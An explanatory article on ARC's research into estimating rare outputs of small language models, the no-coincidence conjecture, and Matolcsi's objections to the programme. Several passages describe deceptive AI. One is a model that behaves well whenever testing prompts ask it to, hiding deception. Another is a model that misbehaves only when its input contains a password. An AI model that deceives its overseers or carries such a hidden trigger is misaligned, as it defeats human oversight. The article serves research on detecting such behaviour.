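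### Rare outputs of small language models

In ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested less ambitious methods on real language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model's most likely next token is a particular target when the input tokens are independent random draws. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, and chose targets with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

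Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the event more common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{event})\Big].$$

For example, 20 fair coins all land heads about once in a million tries. Coins that land heads 90% of the time all land heads in about 12% of tries. If each of those successes counts as (0.5/0.9)^20, about 0.0000078, and every other try counts as zero, the average closely estimates the fair-coin probability after a modest number of tries.

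One version chooses q by using gradients to find the tokens at each position that make the target more likely. The other runs a Markov chain over whole inputs, which can account for interactions between tokens.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. The better one splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, so 10,000 samples give 100 million artificial ones. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

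Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The gradient version did better on the smaller models, and the Markov chain version did better on the larger ones. The method that combines parts of samples came third, and the normal fit was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

The best methods therefore worked by finding inputs that produce the rare output. This is encouraging for small models, but a planted or cryptographic construction would make finding such inputs infeasible. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given 256-bit hash, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero, while treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of 2^-256. This is why ARC still prefers methods that don't have to find an example, even though they did worse in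 these tests.

The tests were also simpler than the problem they represent. Tokens in real text are not independent, and a filter could easily block a single dangerous token. A catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of outputs, none of which is alarming on its own.

### Whether explanations exist and whether anyone can find them

ARC's programme rests on the no-coincidence conjecture. Informally, the conjecture is that any behaviour that would be extremely unlikely by chance has a structural reason. A reversible circuit never sends two different inputs to the same output, so a reversible circuit on three bits rearranges the eight possible inputs. Only one of the 8! = 40,320 possible rearrangements leaves every input unchanged. If a random-looking circuit does this, the conjecture implies that there is a structural reason, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

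A reason can exist even if no one can find it. In the planted colouring problem, the hidden colouring is a short, complete explanation of why the graph has a proper colouring. Solvers may be unable to find it, but the person who planted it can write it down. "Train and explain" is meant to put the explaining algorithm in that person's position.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they found by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can explain the patterns it finds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers'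 work obsolete.

ARC's leading idea for finding explanations is compression. Weights that would be atypical as independent random draws may be typical of a more structured distribution. If the explanation describes that distribution, the estimator can treat the network as random again, which is the case ARC knows how to handle. But ARC doesn't think the idea works as first stated, because a network could begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights. The important structure may then lie in the function's output, and compressing the weights would miss it.

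### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he became very sceptical of its programme, and he puts the chance that the full version works at close to zero. He considers the no-coincidence conjecture doubtful even in mathematics. His example is Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect them to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for this.

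His greater worry is about facts that a model learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of world history, so an explanation of the model has to take this pattern as given. But if an explanation may take any observed pattern as given, it could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. A deceptive model would show the same pattern during testing, so the explanation would not reveal the deception.

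He also doubts that the search for explanations would focus on the right ones. A model may rely on the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might try to derive the theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and run out of computation before it reached anything related to deception.

ARC now aims to explain everything about purely computational systems, such as a chess network that plays a known opponent. It expects to predict how much losing the queen reduces the network's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing games with the same amount of computation. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, to cover all the learned structure, rather than dividing a limited budget between explanations of different behaviours as before. The estimator would work out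 unstructured details by running for longer.

ARC wants the simplest set of facts learned from data that implies the network's performance. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not start from it.

These answers are clearer than the earlier plan, but they are untested and more ambitious. ARC has put aside the work on real data until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do for the 432-parameter network. One of its researchers agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic application to alignment will have to deal with facts learned from data.

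### Rare behaviour and partial understanding

ARC's methods could come to predict average behaviour well and still fail to predict rare behaviour. Training repeatedly tests a model on common inputs, so the structure behind its common behaviour affects the loss. An event that never occurs in training doesn't affect the loss, and it may depend on an unusual combination of components. Matolcsi also worries that the estimator's errors will be larger than very small probabilities. An estimate that is accurate to one in a million cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero.

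The random MLPs are a counterexample to any general rule of this kind, since the advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer. But the rare event in those networks was an unusually large sum of many small contributions, and the average size and spread of those contributions largely determine how often that happens. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular password is different, because its average behaviour contains almost no information about the password.

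Other researchers think that interpretability can be useful without solving the general problem. To catch a model that deceives its users, they may need only one internal signal that reliably accompanies deception, and the hardness theorems don't rule out such a signal in a particular model. Matolcsi himself thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's work will produce some useful technique even if the full programme fails.

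Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. By his estimate, a general solution will probably be unnecessary, although he warns that developers could still apply the existing methods badly. He also argues that detecting misalignment is of limited use if nobody knows how to correct it, but that developers could train a model directly against a good enough estimate of its behaviour.

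ARC's researchers understand only part of the 432-parameter network. They generalised what they learned from five of its neurons to design a larger network by hand, which gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they don't know what most of the other 11 neurons do, so they still can't derive the trained network's error rate from its weights or predict, without running it, which lists it will get wrong.
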